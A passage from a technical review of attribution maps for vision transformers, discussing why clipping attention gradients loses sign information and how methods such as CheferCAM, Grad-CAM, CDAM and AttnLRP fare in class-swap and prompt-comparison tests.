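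The ablation isolates the effect of the ReLU but measures only how masking affects the labelled class. The DEX-AR ablation described earlier measures only how much the maps overlap with the labelled object. Neither experiment compares the maps for two classes in one image.

### The sign of an attention gradient

There is also a theoretical reason not to clip attention gradients. Each token offers the others some content, its value vector $v_j$, and a head sends token i the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. With $g_i$ for the gradient of the score at this sum, the derivative with respect to one weight is

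$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i\cdot v_j$$

Adding the same vector $u$ to every value vector raises each weighted sum by exactly $u$, because the attention weights in a row add up to 1. The bias of the following linear layer can subtract $u$, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. However, every derivative with respect to a weight in row $i$ changes by $g_i \cdot u$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that row's weighted sum. If the derivatives are 2 for a cat patch and −1 for a dog patch, and the change adds 2 to both, clipping negative values to zero gives 2 and 0 for the original network but 4 and 1 for the altered one. The dog patch then appears only on the altered network's map, although both networks compute the same function.

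Adding the same function to all logits causes the same problem. Only differences between derivatives within a row have a definite meaning, since a head can't attend more to one token without attending less to the others. Taking the gradient at the scores before the attention softmax solves this, because that gradient contains each derivative minus the row's weighted average.

The signed method AttnLRP includes a subtraction of this kind. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$, outputs $p_i$ and incoming relevance $R_i$, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the rule

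$$R_i^{\text{new}} = x_i\Big(R_i - p_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

If two tokens each have a weight of one half and their relevances are 3 and 1, the brackets become 1 and −1. A token with less than its share of the relevance therefore counts against the other. Achtibat and colleagues object that CheferCAM can make only positive attributions and ignores counteracting evidence.

Achtibat and colleagues found that signed rules gave noisy maps on ViTs, though not on language models, so for ViTs they use a rule in the linear layers that gives positive contributions extra weight. On images, AttnLRP therefore lies between the signed rules and z-plus. They report that it is more faithful than earlier methods, but faithfulness to one output doesn't show that the map separates two classes.

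### Swapping the class

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, tested class discrimination directly. Their own method, CDAM, multiplies the tokens that enter the last attention layer by their gradients and adds up the signed products. With $T_{ik}$ for the k-th number in token i, the value for class c is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_k T_{ik}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial T_{ik}}$$

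This is linear approximation, applied here to a single late layer.

For 1,000 ImageNet pictures with several objects, Brocki and colleagues computed maps for two of the classes present. They blurred pixels in the order of each map, from most to least relevant and the reverse, while tracking the logit of *one* class. The area between the two curves measures how well the map ranks pixels for that class. A good map for the other class should score about zero or less. Brocki and colleagues report the score with the right map and the drop after the swap, from which the score with the wrong map follows:

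| Method | Right class's map | Wrong class's map | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Gradient times input | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| CheferCAM | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |

CheferCAM and Grad-CAM score equally when they explain the right class. With the wrong class's map, Grad-CAM's score falls to about zero, but CheferCAM's remains more than half as high as before. CheferCAM's maps evidently depend on the class, but a large part of them is the same for both classes. CheferCAM still had the best score of all in the same blurring test on a random sample of ImageNet pictures, so, as with convolutional networks, this weakness doesn't show up on the usual pictures.

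The comparison suggests that the treatment of sign is the cause, but the methods also differ in other ways. CDAM and this version of Grad-CAM use only the last block, while CheferCAM uses all of them. Depth alone can't be the cause, because gradient times input and integrated gradients pass their signal through every layer and their maps for the wrong class still score close to zero. CheferCAM also multiplies by attention weights, which are the same for every class and could produce what its maps for different classes have in common.

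FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds assembled from known parts, gives a more favourable result. Its target sensitivity score measures whether the map follows the class being explained. Bousselham and colleagues reported scores of 0.97 for LeGrad, 0.95 for Transformer attribution and 0.48 for Grad-CAM. If the score only counts whether a part gets more relevance for its own class than for another, maps that differ only slightly between classes can still score well. Differences in how Grad-CAM was adapted probably also explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

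Khakzar and colleagues changed only the treatment of sign in VGG-16 and then swapped the class, but none of these transformer studies does the same. The simplest such test would be to remove the step in CheferCAM or LeGrad that keeps only positive values, then repeat the experiment of Brocki and colleagues.

### Changing the text prompt

Vision-language models allow many more comparisons because any phrase can serve as the class. Bousselham and colleagues computed maps for the objects labelled in OpenImages photos, which cover 5,827 classes. On a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, the overlap scores were 48.38 for LeGrad, 8.72 for Grad-CAM and 5.87 for CheferCAM. The threshold was again fixed at 0.5, which penalises maps with a few very bright spots. The score also doesn't distinguish maps that highlight the background from maps that highlight another named object.

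They found clearer evidence of class-blindness in SigLIP, another vision-language model, where every method they tried highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. To correct this, they computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked out every place where that map exceeded 0.8. This crude contrast between prompts removes what all prompts share, but not what only "cat" and "dog" share.

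Results from ordinary classifiers may not apply to CLIP-type models. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) scored explanations decoded from patch tokens on pictures with labelled object parts. Eleven of the 14 ViT classifiers scored above 97, while the CLIP-type models, including SigLIP, scored between 2 and 23. A test of sign handling would therefore need to cover both kinds of model. For CLIP-type models, it would also need to compare the maps for two prompts that each name something in the picture.
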